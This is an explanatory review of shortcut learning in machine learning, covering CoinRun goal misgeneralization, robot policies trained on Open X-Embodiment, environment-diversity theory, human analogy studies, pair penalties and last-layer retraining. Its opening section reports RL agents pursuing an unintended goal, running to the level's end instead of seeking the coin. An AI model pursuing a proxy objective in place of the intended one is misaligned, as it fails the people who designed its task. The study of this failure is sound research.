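CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must collect a coin while avoiding obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents, programs that learn to act from rewards, perform on levels they have not seen. The game can generate any number of levels. According to *Network Randomization* (2019), the levels vary in their backgrounds (34 options), ground (6 kinds) and moving obstacles (9 kinds), but the coin is always at the far right.

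Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then placed the coin at random. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to play well across varied scenery and layouts, but they had not learned to seek the coin.

Success rates can hide this failure because an agent can pick up many coins just by running into them. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, and the agent still collected randomly placed coins in 59% of test levels. To estimate how often agents collect coins by accident, Langosco and colleagues used coins that the agents could not see. The agents missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so they had not ignored the coin entirely.

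Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. An agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level earns nothing there, and memorising the exceptions may be hard when every level is different. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

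Other tasks needed more variety. Langosco's group also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents still used location as a cue unless the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training.

In a second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. Location no longer helped the agents find it, but its colour and shape still always appeared together. When the agents later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted them to follow colour or shape, which the training data did not specify. Randomising one feature removes only the shortcut that relies on that feature.

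### Many robot datasets in one

Large robot datasets usually combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own room, cameras and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that this structure creates shortcuts. A policy is a network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. In a simulated scene, the researchers told three policies to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently went to pick up a coke can instead. The policies' training data included both tasks, but in different sub-datasets.

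All three had learned from Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of more than a million recorded episodes. Xing's group examined 27 of its sub-datasets. They used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each episode into a vector of length 1, so that similar images had nearby vectors. Their diversity measure for a sub-dataset is

diversity = 1 / average of e^(−t‖a − b‖²),

where a and b are the vectors of two randomly chosen images and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. With t = 20, the measure would be about 1.5 if every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.99, and about 55 if every pair had a similarity of 0.9. The disparity measure uses the same formula, but takes a and b from different sub-datasets. It is high when the sub-datasets contain few images that resemble each other.

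OXE's sub-datasets were far less diverse than common image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a newer robot dataset designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than those collections. The sub-datasets also formed separate clusters with little overlap. At the broadest settings of the similarity measure, they looked more alike than ordinary image datasets do, because almost all of them show a robot at an indoor table. Close matches between them were still rare. Of 182,158 tasks, 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

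These measures describe how images are spread out, but they don't show whether camera position predicts the task or whether a policy uses it. The researchers say they could not precisely measure how much task-relevant features varied, such as where the target objects were.

### What one feature reveals about another

The theory in the paper connects this structure to shortcuts. Let u be a feature that matters for the task, such as the position of an object, and v one that doesn't, such as the camera viewpoint. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits: 1 bit for two equally likely values, 3 bits for eight. Mutual information, I(u,v), is the number of bits by which knowing one feature reduces the uncertainty about the other. Xing and colleagues measure the association by

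2I(u,v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

which is 0 for independent features and 1 when each determines the other. They consider a dataset made of two equally large subsets and assume that u and v are independent within each.

The paper's first proposition covers two subsets that share no values of either feature. The association is then 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of the entropies of both features in both subsets. If each subset contains two equally likely positions and two equally likely viewpoints, C is 4 bits and the association is 0.5. With eight of each, C is 12 bits and the association is 0.25.

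The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases because a viewpoint still identifies its subset with certainty, which halves the number of possible positions, from four to two in the first case and from sixteen to eight in the second. More variety within the subsets only increases the total uncertainty that this bit is divided by. The viewpoint stays informative however much variety is added, but the added variety can still help by making the shortcut less accurate. Guessing the position from the viewpoint alone succeeds half the time with two positions per subset and one time in eight with eight.

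If both subsets contain the same positions in the same proportions, the viewpoint gives no information about the position, even if the subsets have no viewpoints in common.

The second proposition is meant to cover overlap. It gives an upper limit on the association,

1 − C / (C + 4 − O),

where O adds up the share of each subset's examples that have values found in both subsets, for both features. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap. At O = 0 the limit equals the first formula, and at O = 4 it is zero.

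The limit is wrong as printed. Suppose the two subsets are the same size and both features take the same two values in each, with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 in one subset and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other. The features are independent within each subset, as the theory requires. The overlap is complete, so the formula puts the limit at zero. But in the combined data the features agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of examples, compared with 50% if they were independent. Their mutual information is about 0.32 bits, and each feature has an entropy of 1 bit, so the association is about 0.32.

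No assumption in the paper or its appendix excludes this case. The proof sets every term with a shared value to zero because the features are independent within each subset, but combining two such subsets can create a dependence. The step would be valid if every shared value were equally common in both subsets. The advice to make subsets overlap therefore needs a condition on how often the shared values occur in each subset. In the pneumonia study, both hospital systems had patients with and without the disease, but the difference in their disease rates was enough to create a shortcut.

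Policies tend to follow the camera view and neglect the instruction. The researchers suggest this happens because, in OXE, the images from different sub-datasets are further apart than the instructions are. They show that, for a linear model, moving the subsets further apart along one feature makes the first training step on that feature larger, as tripling the size of the shortcut feature did in the two-feature example above.

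### Tests with simulated and real robot arms

The controlled experiments used LIBERO, a simulation in which a robot arm had to move a bowl onto a plate. The bowl could start in ten positions, each with its own instruction. Xing's group trained policies on two subsets, each pairing one set of positions with one range of camera viewpoints, and then tested them with the pairings swapped. The group recorded success, and people also watched videos of the trials and scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for unclear behaviour and 0 for following the instruction.

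The experiments tested π0, which other researchers had trained on large robot datasets, and two smaller policies trained from scratch. Wider viewpoint ranges within each subset, or a shorter distance between the two ranges, reduced shortcut behaviour in all three. Every policy went from never succeeding on the swapped pairings to succeeding at least sometimes. More bowl positions per subset also helped every policy except Diffusion Policy, which received no written instructions.

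The researchers chose viewpoint settings around the point where behaviour changed, so the experiments show that the effect exists but not how large it is in ordinary datasets. Widening the ranges may also have helped by bringing the training viewpoints closer to the test ones. In the experiment on positions, each position came with 200 demonstrations, so adding positions also added data.

Adding viewpoints to the data can make viewpoint more dependent on the task. In one experiment, researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, and the success rate of one policy, MiniVLA, fell to zero. If the ten tasks are equally common and five share each of the original viewpoints, a viewpoint carries 1 bit of information about the task before the change and 3.3 bits after it, which is enough to identify the task.

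The experiment on a physical robot arm started with 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, filmed from the left, and 20 of moving a snack bag, filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table each time. After training on these, π0 often moved the bag that training had paired with the camera's position, whatever the instruction. The researchers tried adding demonstrations with a third object filmed from both sides, and separately tried using an image generator to show each original demonstration from the other camera's position.

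| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both sides | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views from the other side | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object helped even though each bag still appeared from only one side. If the third object makes up half the demonstrations from each camera, the mutual information between object and camera falls from 1 bit to 0.5, so the two are less dependent but not independent. π0 seems to have learned to use the instructions from the third object, and then used them for the bags as well.

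Each condition had only ten trials, and adding the third object also added demonstrations. Isolating the effect of overlap would have required a comparison with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original bags from their original sides. This objection applies less to the generated views because they add no new movements.

In another experiment, one subset showed a banana on a yellow tablecloth and the other showed a watermelon on a bare table, each filmed by a different camera. Digitally swapping the fruits between the scenes lowered the shortcut score on the real arm from 0.8 to about 0.25. All these tests used small datasets with a known shortcut. The researchers have not tried the remedies on the whole of OXE, or identified the shortcuts used by policies trained on it.

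### How different the environments must be

Researchers who do not know which feature is the shortcut cannot deliberately balance it, but they can collect data in several environments and hope that the shortcut's relation to the label changes while the core feature's stays the same. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study when such data is enough to distinguish the two features.

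The number γ measures environment diversity by how much the average value of a shortcut feature, for given core features, differs between environments, using the shortcut feature that differs most. In the paper's main model, the label is a linear function of the core features plus noise. Each shortcut feature in environment e is the label multiplied by a strength μₑ, plus noise. If the strengths are the same in every environment, γ is zero, and comparing environments cannot identify the core features even with unlimited data, because the shortcut's relation to the label is just as stable as the core features'.

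When the strengths do differ, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (Eγ²),

where d is the total number of features, k the number of core features and E the number of environments. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 therefore reduces the required number by a factor of 36.

In simulations, the same increase in γ raised feature selection accuracy, the share of selected features that were core features, from 0.20 to 1.00. With the default setting of 4 core features among 20, random selection would score 0.20, so at γ = 0.1 the method did no better than chance. Increasing the number of examples per environment from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy less, from 0.70 to 1.00.

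The formula makes the strong assumptions that all features follow normal distributions, that the core features have the same distribution and the same relation to the label everywhere, and that the environments differ along every possible combination of shortcut features. With 16 shortcut features, the last condition requires at least 17 environments, though Zhou and colleagues note that fewer can be enough when the variation has a simpler structure. The default simulation had only four, so it supports the general trend but does not test the theorem under its own conditions. Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which the data contain enough information to identify the core features, but no efficient algorithm can find them if a certain search problem is as hard as the researchers assume.

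This kind of diversity is different from independence. If the background matches the bird in 95% of images in one environment and 75% in another, comparing the two could reveal that the background is unreliable. But it still matches in 85% of the pooled images, so using it improves predictions in ordinary training. If the background is instead independent of the bird in every environment, γ is zero, yet using the background does not improve predictions on the pooled data.

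The paper's tests on image datasets mix the two ideas. For ColoredMNIST, handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label, the researchers varied how much the correlation differed between environments. For CelebA and Waterbirds, they reduced the correlation that the environments shared from 0.9 to zero. They compared pooled training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and with a method that gives more weight to the worst group. Worst-group accuracy changed as follows from low to high diversity:

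| Dataset | Pooled training | IRM | Group weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 54% → 76% | 61% → 84% | not tested |
| CelebA | 76% → 89% | 82% → 90% | 85% → 91% |
| Waterbirds | 68% → 84% | 74% → 86% | 79% → 87% |

On all three datasets, pooled training on the better data beat every special method trained on the worse data. On CelebA and Waterbirds, where the shared correlation was gone, the best special method beat pooled training by only two or three points. On ColoredMNIST, IRM still beat pooled training by eight points.

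## The view that comparing examples teaches what single examples cannot

Varied data makes a shortcut useless, while the rival proposal uses the relations between examples to steer the network away from a shortcut that still predicts the label. If two photographs show the same duck, first on a lake and then on a lawn, whatever changed cannot determine what kind of bird it is. If another pair shows a duck and a sparrow on the same lake, the background cannot be what distinguishes them. Training on the pooled photographs discards both facts, because the loss treats all four as unrelated. The network then has to rely on how often each feature occurs with each label, and those frequencies may favour the wrong feature.

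The idea has a long history in research on human learning.

### Structure-mapping

Most of what two things have in common is irrelevant to an analogy between them. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something, whether or not both are cylindrical. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, set out rules for which parts of an analogy count. Her theory represents knowledge as statements about objects, which describe either an attribute of one object ("the sun is yellow") or a relation between two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). When people hear that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system, they match the nucleus to the sun and the electron to the planet, then discard the attributes and try to keep the relations. They therefore infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

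People keep only some relations when they draw an analogy. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over when people compare the solar system to an atom. Gentner explains this by a systematicity principle: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, attraction, distance and orbit constrain one another (if the planet were more massive, the sun would revolve around it), but temperature plays no part in that system.

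This theory describes how people interpret analogies. It applies to learning because, according to Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), comparing two analogous examples makes their common structure more salient, so people can apply it elsewhere. They call such comparison the best-established way to get people to transfer a relation to a new problem.

The theory applies only partly to shortcuts. It starts from knowledge in the form of objects, attributes and relations, whereas an image classifier starts from pixels. Preferring relations is also different from preferring core features, since the shortcut in Waterbirds, "the bird stands on water", is a relation by Gentner's definition. The theory's method of choosing examples still applies, and the examples should share the core feature and differ in as much else as possible.

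### Studying the same cases together or separately

Many of the experiments use a medical puzzle called the radiation problem. A patient has an inoperable tumour, and radiation strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people find this solution unaided, and about 30% find it after reading a story in which soldiers converge on a fort. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, found that readers of such a story tended to produce the matching solution if they also received a hint to use it. Many of those who failed without a hint probably had the knowledge they needed but did not think to apply it.

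Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, proposed that people transfer a solution more easily once they form a schema, a general description of the problem and its solution that leaves out details such as the soldiers or the tumour. Some participants read two stories and wrote descriptions of their similarities. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), Gick and Holyoak sorted these descriptions into three levels by how many key aspects of the solution they included. Participants who wrote better descriptions were more likely to solve the radiation problem, with or without a hint.

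However, people who write better descriptions may simply be better at puzzles. Some of the benefit could also come from reading two stories instead of one. To isolate the effect of comparison, an experiment has to give the same examples to people who compare them and people who don't.

Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (2003), in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, tested whether comparing cases teaches more than studying them separately, using 270 management students and sales managers. Working in teams of two, they spent about 20 minutes on two short cases, one about a merchant and a buyer negotiating over a shipment of goods and the other about two brothers negotiating over an inherited farm. Both disputes end in a contingent contract, an agreement whose terms depend on an uncertain future event. Some teams analysed each case separately, while others looked for the key parallels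 between the two. Everyone then negotiated a new deal that did not resemble either case on the surface but left room for a contingent contract. Another group negotiated without any training.

| Training | Negotiations that ended in a contingent contract |
|---|---|
| Compared the two cases | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Studied the two cases separately | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| None | 50 of 213 (23%) |

Studying two clear examples separately made no measurable difference. The gap between the two trained groups is suggestive rather than firm (p = 0.06). It was larger in the same researchers' earlier experiments, in which people trained and negotiated alone. In those, 47 of 81 people who compared the cases used the strategy, against 20 of 83 who studied them separately. *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 1999) reports one of these experiments,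 in which business students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy.

The teams' written reports offer an explanation. Raters found the general principle in 21 of 38 reports from the comparison condition and 12 of 38 from the separate condition. Only 18% of participants in the separate condition referred to the first case when discussing the second.

This is close to the experiment one would want for networks, because the teams studied the same examples for about the same time but had different tasks. However, the teams asked for "key parallels" could tell from the instructions that the cases had something important in common, which the other teams had to discover for themselves.

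### The size of the effect in people

Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013), in *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, combined 57 experiments with 336 tests. They measured the benefit of comparison by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores in units of the standard deviation. It averaged 0.60 across experiments and 0.50 across tests, but it depended on what the other group did:

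| What the other group did | Benefit of comparison (d) |
|---|---|
| Studied one case | 0.92 |
| Studied cases that were not all analogous | 0.82 |
| Studied nothing | 0.69 |
| Had a lecture or solved problems | 0.49 |
| Studied the same cases one after another | 0.37 |

The relevant figure is 0.37, because it comes from the only tests in which both groups saw the same examples. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average learner who compared the cases did better than about 64% of those who studied them in sequence. Some of the larger figures also include the benefit of having more material. Alfieri and colleagues describe an experiment that taught four-year-olds a made-up word, "blicket", using either one hat or two. Children who saw both a baseball cap and a fedora applied the word to a sombrero more readily than to an igloo, which resembled the hats in shape and colour. Those who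 saw one hat remained uncertain. The second hat helped the children ignore a misleading resemblance, but it also gave them an extra example, so the experiment cannot show whether comparing the hats mattered.

The benefit of comparing examples fell from 0.57 on an immediate test to 0.22 on a later day. It was larger when learners looked only for similarities (0.68) than when they looked for both similarities and differences (0.28). Alfieri's group notes that most of the experiments taught a single concept, and that most of the tests did not explicitly require people to tell concepts apart, as a classifier must. The human evidence therefore supports pairing two examples of the same thing more strongly than contrasting examples of different things.

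Gentner co-authored 26 of the 57 experiments, so results from other researchers matter. Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2017), in *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction*, write that comparison helps people recognise which features are important. But the three mathematics experiments by Rittle-Johnson's group in the meta-analysis had effects of 0.25, 0.23 and −0.10, none clearly different from zero.

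### From people to networks

These experiments show that people can learn more from the same examples when the task makes them relate the examples to one another. But people also bring prior knowledge to the task. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) contrasts people, who have common-sense expectations about the physical world and human behaviour, with statistical systems, which typically rely on correlations. A manager who compares the shipment with the farm already has some idea of what might matter in a negotiation, whereas a network that starts from random parameters has no such knowledge. Two photographs of cows on grass have both the cow and the grass in common, so a loss that rewards the network for finding what they share may strengthen the shortcut.

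People and networks also fail for different reasons. People who studied the cases separately often missed the common principle, and people who know a useful story often fail to think of it. A network does not have to recall its training examples one by one, because every example changes the same parameters. Pooled training therefore already combines information from thousands of examples. In the original two-feature example, where the core feature was always right, a single counterexample was enough to make the model eventually rely on that feature, without any pairing.

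The human results are a good reason to try comparison on networks, but they do not show that it will work. Analogy training, which puts several examples into one input, most closely resembles the human studies. The argument for comparison would be stronger if researchers identified something that pooled training could not learn from its data even with unlimited time and examples.

### When the shortcut is the better predictor

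Core features are often noisy. A branch may hide half the bird, or a scan may not show early pneumonia. To include this noise in the two-feature model, let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature x₁ equals y in 80% of examples and −y in the rest. The shortcut feature x₂ equals 3y in 95% of examples and −3y in the rest. For a given label, the errors of the two features are independent.

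A feature's log-odds measure how strongly it supports the label it points to. They are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the core feature and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the shortcut feature. Because the errors are independent, the best classifier adds these numbers when the features agree and subtracts one from the other when they disagree. The weights are therefore w₁ = 1.39 and w₂ = 2.94/3 = 0.98.

The model therefore follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree, which is the right choice on the training distribution. Only the core feature is correct in 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of examples, and only the shortcut feature is correct in 0.2 × 0.95 = 19%, so the shortcut is correct in 19/23, or 83%, of disagreements. More examples of the same kind would only make the weight estimates more precise. The coloured digits described earlier had the same problem.

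Hermann's group counted reliance on a shortcut as bias only when it exceeded the statistical optimum. By that standard this classifier has no bias, yet its worst-group accuracy is zero.

### What a pair adds

Now add pairs of examples that show the same object with its shortcut feature changed. The core feature x₁ is the same in both, while x₂ is +3 in one and −3 in the other. Before the model takes the sign, its outputs for the two examples are

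w₁x₁ + 3w₂ and w₁x₁ − 3w₂.

Their average is w₁x₁, and each output is 3w₂ away from it, in opposite directions. The variance within the pair is therefore

½[(3w₂)² + (−3w₂)²] = 9w₂².

The core weight has cancelled out. If training adds this variance to the pooled loss, multiplied by a constant λ, the penalty falls on the shortcut weight alone. With λ = 1, the shortcut's contribution to the output drops from 2.94 to about 0.14, while the core feature's falls only from 1.39 to about 1.32. Any λ above roughly 0.07 is enough for the core feature to win every disagreement. The two classifiers then compare as follows:

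| Test data | Pooled training | With the pair penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut feature right 95% of the time (i.i.d.) | 95% | 80% |
| Shortcut feature right 50% of the time | 50% | 80% |
| Shortcut feature right 5% of the time | 5% | 80% |

The penalty lowers i.i.d. accuracy by 15 points, so a researcher who chose λ by i.i.d. accuracy would set it too low to have much effect. Conditional variance regularisation builds on this kind of penalty. Gradient supervision instead uses pairs in which the core feature changes.

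Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, give a more general argument. They treat an image as the product of core factors, which alone generate the label, and non-core factors such as the background. The correlation between core and non-core factors can change from one setting to another. They note that training on pooled data does not distinguish the core factors' correlation with the label from that of the non-core factors. In their terms, two images with the same core factors but different non-core factors form a contrastive pair, and a network is causal-invariant if it makes the same prediction for both images in every such pair. They prove that a causal-invariant network with the lowest possible loss on the training distribution also has the lowest possible loss in any new setting whose core factors all occur in the training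 distribution.

The theorem does not cover the noisy example. In Zhang's model, the background adds no information about the label once the core factors are known, so ignoring it need not raise the training loss. Invariance then chooses between rules that fit the training data equally well, such as shape and location in the stars and moons. In the noisy example, the lowest training loss requires the shortcut feature, so no classifier can both reach that loss and be invariant to the feature, and the penalty has to move the classifier away from the best fit to the training data.

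The theorem also requires invariance on every possible pair, but training can enforce it only on the collected pairs. A large network could satisfy the penalty by memorising a detail of each paired image and using those details to give both images in a pair the same output. It would still rely on the background in new images, much as a network can memorise counterexamples and keep the shortcut.

### The same result from independent data

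A supporter of varied data can answer that the new images caused the improvement and comparing them was unnecessary. Each object appears once with each value of the shortcut feature, so that feature is independent of the label among the paired images. Pooled training on only such images, each labelled and entered separately, reaches the weights (1.39, 0), which training with the penalty approaches as λ grows. Unpaired photographs with random backgrounds would work just as well.

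When only part of the training set is paired, the result of pooled training depends on how large that part is:

| Share of images that come from pairs | Shortcut feature right | Its log-odds | Pooled training follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 2.94 | Shortcut |
| 10% | 90.5% | 2.25 | Shortcut |
| One third | 80% | 1.39 | Neither (a tie) |
| Half | 72.5% | 0.97 | Core feature |
| All | 50% | 0 | Core feature |

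The penalty needs far fewer pairs. In this model one pair is enough, because every pair has the same variance, 9w₂². The pair also needs no label, because the formula does not contain one.

This advantage is exaggerated because the model has only one shortcut weight, which any pair exposes. In a real network, one duck on two backgrounds would constrain the response only to those backgrounds and perhaps to similar ones, so training would need many pairs. Pooled training can also do without pairs if the value of the shortcut feature is known for every training example. Counting each counterexample 19 times in the loss then makes the feature independent of the label.

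That requires knowing what the shortcut is, while pairing requires knowing which examples belong together, which can be easier to find out. A photographer who follows one duck from a lake to a lawn knows that the pictures show the same bird, and can pair them without suspecting that the background, the lighting or any other particular feature is a shortcut.

The pairs still have to vary the shortcut feature, and they can do harm if the core feature changes too. For example, if a patient is X-rayed at two different hospitals and catches pneumonia between the visits, the penalty on that pair discourages the network from detecting pneumonia.

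## The view that the right features are already learned and need reweighting

Varying the data and comparing examples both aim to change what a network learns. A third view is that ordinary training has often already taught the network the features it needs. A network that labels a duck on a lawn as a landbird may represent the duck well but give the lawn too much weight. If so, a few hundred examples in which the type of bird is independent of the background would be enough to correct it, without large-scale variety or comparison.

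The weighting happens in the last layer. In a standard classifier, the earlier layers turn an image x into a representation h(x), and the last layer computes a score

w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + b,

whose sign decides between two classes. In ResNet-50 the representation has 2,048 numbers. If some of them describe the bird and others the background, new weights are enough to remove the shortcut.

### Core features inside a biased network

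Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They tested it on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Background matches in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
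|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row had seen no counterexamples, yet it recognised the birds as well as the others did once the background was removed. For a network trained on Waterbirds, the score for a whole image was roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Reweighting can work in that case because the shortcut is one term in a sum.

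These networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned the bird features there. A harder test used networks that started from random parameters. Its images, like those of Shah and colleagues, showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second picture that determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a linear classifier fitted to the network's representations could identify the lower picture almost as well as a network trained on the lower pictures alone.

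When the match was perfect, the network's worst-group accuracy was zero, and how much it had learned about the lower picture depended on what that picture showed. Kirichenko's group measured this by fitting a linear classifier to the network's representations, and did the same for a control network trained only on the 0s and 1s. When the lower picture was a handwritten 7 or 9, the control reached 92% accuracy and the network trained on the full images reached 99%. When it was a car or a truck, the control reached 61% and the network trained on the full images did about the same. That network had apparently learned almost nothing about vehicles, so reweighting its features could not have fixed the problem.

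### Refitting the last layer

Deep feature reweighting, the method that Kirichenko and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. Train the network normally on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Freeze the earlier layers and discard the last one.
3. From held-out data with group labels, take every example in the smallest group and an equal number, drawn at random, from each of the others.
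4. Compute the representations of these examples and fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes many of them to zero, which helps because there are more weights than examples.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the weights.

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) report in *SAGE* that such a balanced set contains 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. With sets of this kind, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on each dataset.

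Collecting the CelebA set takes more work than training on it. Its 182 blond men make up less than 1% of the 19,867 validation images, so someone has to label many faces to find them.

Holding out the balanced data also improved the result on CelebA, though it made no difference on Waterbirds. When the researchers drew the balanced set from the training data, the result on CelebA was only 80.7%. The network had already trained on those blond men and may have memorised some of them, which would make their representations a poor guide to new ones. The result rose to 89.0% when the researchers removed the counterexamples from step 1 and used them only to fit the last layer.

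### Weighting groups during training

Older methods rebalance the groups while the whole network trains. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average:

min over f of max over g of L_g(f),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice each group has a weight, and each step multiplies that weight by e^(ηL_g) before rescaling the weights to sum to one. With η = 0.01, a group with a loss of 2.0 gains on a group with a loss of 0.1 by a factor of 1.02 per step, or 6.7 over 100 steps if the losses stay the same. A large network can drive every group's training loss to nearly zero by memorising, which leaves the weights nothing to act on. Sagawa's group therefore combined the method with strong regularisation.

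Idrissi and colleagues showed that a simpler method performs almost as well. It randomly discards training examples until the groups are equal in size, as Sagawa's group had done with CelebA. On Waterbirds, this keeps 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 of the 4,795 images. Showing the 56 rare images more often would avoid discarding the others, but Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this does not produce a robust classifier, probably because of memorisation.

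Just Train Twice, by Liu and colleagues, tries to do without group labels in training. It trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the training examples the first got wrong. The first network's training has to stop early, because a network trained for long enough may make no mistakes on the training data. The method relies on most of the mistakes being counterexamples to the shortcut, though some will be difficult or mislabelled images.

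Kirichenko and colleagues list worst-group accuracy for all four methods, along with the group labels that each one uses:

| Method | Group labels in training data | Group labels in validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | To choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Discarding to balance | Yes | To choose settings | 89.1% | 85.6% |
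| Group DRO | Yes | To choose settings | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | No | To choose settings and fit the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Labels matter a great deal even when they are used only to choose settings. Without them, Just Train Twice reaches 40.6% on CelebA, which is worse than ordinary training, according to figures Luo and colleagues take from an earlier paper.

More recent methods have not moved far beyond these results. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compare methods that all have group labels for both training and validation data. Some of their worst-group accuracies are:

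| Method | What it does | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high loss | 78.6% | 89.0% | 76.0% |
| LISA | Blends examples from different groups | 88.7% | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| PDE | Starts with balanced data, then adds the rest | 90.3% | 91.0% | 65.8% |
| SCER (Park's method) | Adds a penalty on representations to the worst-group loss | 91.2% | 91.4% | 76.8% |

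SCER beats group DRO by 2.4 points on CelebA and 0.8 on MultiNLI. Its lead on Waterbirds is much larger, but group DRO's score there is 13 points lower than the 91.4% in the earlier table. Park's group took several rows from other papers, and such a large difference for the same method suggests that the training set-up can matter more than the choice of method.

SCER's penalty relies on a comparison between groups instead of single examples. The average representation of waterbirds on water minus that of waterbirds on land gives a background direction. The average for waterbirds minus that for landbirds on the same background gives a bird direction. The penalty discourages last-layer weights that align with the background direction and encourages those that align with the bird direction. On ColorMNIST with a 95% correlation, removing both terms of the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy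 from 72.8% to 70.7%, with the same images and group labels. With a 99% correlation, SCER scored 56.0% and group DRO 38.7%. Comparing groups therefore seems to help most when counterexamples are very rare.

### Where the features come from

On Waterbirds, the features that "ordinary training" had learned came largely from pretraining on ImageNet, which is itself a form of varied data. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random parameters instead, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%. They also took a network trained on ImageNet and fitted only a last layer to the balanced set, with no other training on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.7%.

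CelebA has 34 times as many training images, and results on it depend less on pretraining. The refitted network still reached 85.0% when it started from random parameters. Using ImageNet features without training on the faces gave 73.1%.

Refitting the last layer also reduced reliance on texture less than it reduced reliance on backgrounds. Fitting a new last layer to the repainted photographs of Stylized-ImageNet raised a standard network's preference for shape from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% when the whole network was trained on them. The original features evidently contained some information about shape.

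### An objection from skin images

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests the method on photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches stuck to the skin appear in 46% of benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. To balance the groups, the researchers digitally added patches to some malignant validation and test images. They refitted the last layer on a validation set of 240 images, 60 from each group.

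| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy on the worst group improved from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before refitting. After refitting, the worst group was benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose from 64.4% to 77.7%.

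Some of the change is probably unrelated to patches. Only 12% of the training images are malignant, compared with half of the balanced set, so the new layer would tend to predict "malignant" more often. That alone would raise accuracy on malignant lesions and lower it on benign ones. Accuracy averaged over the two groups without patches rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%.

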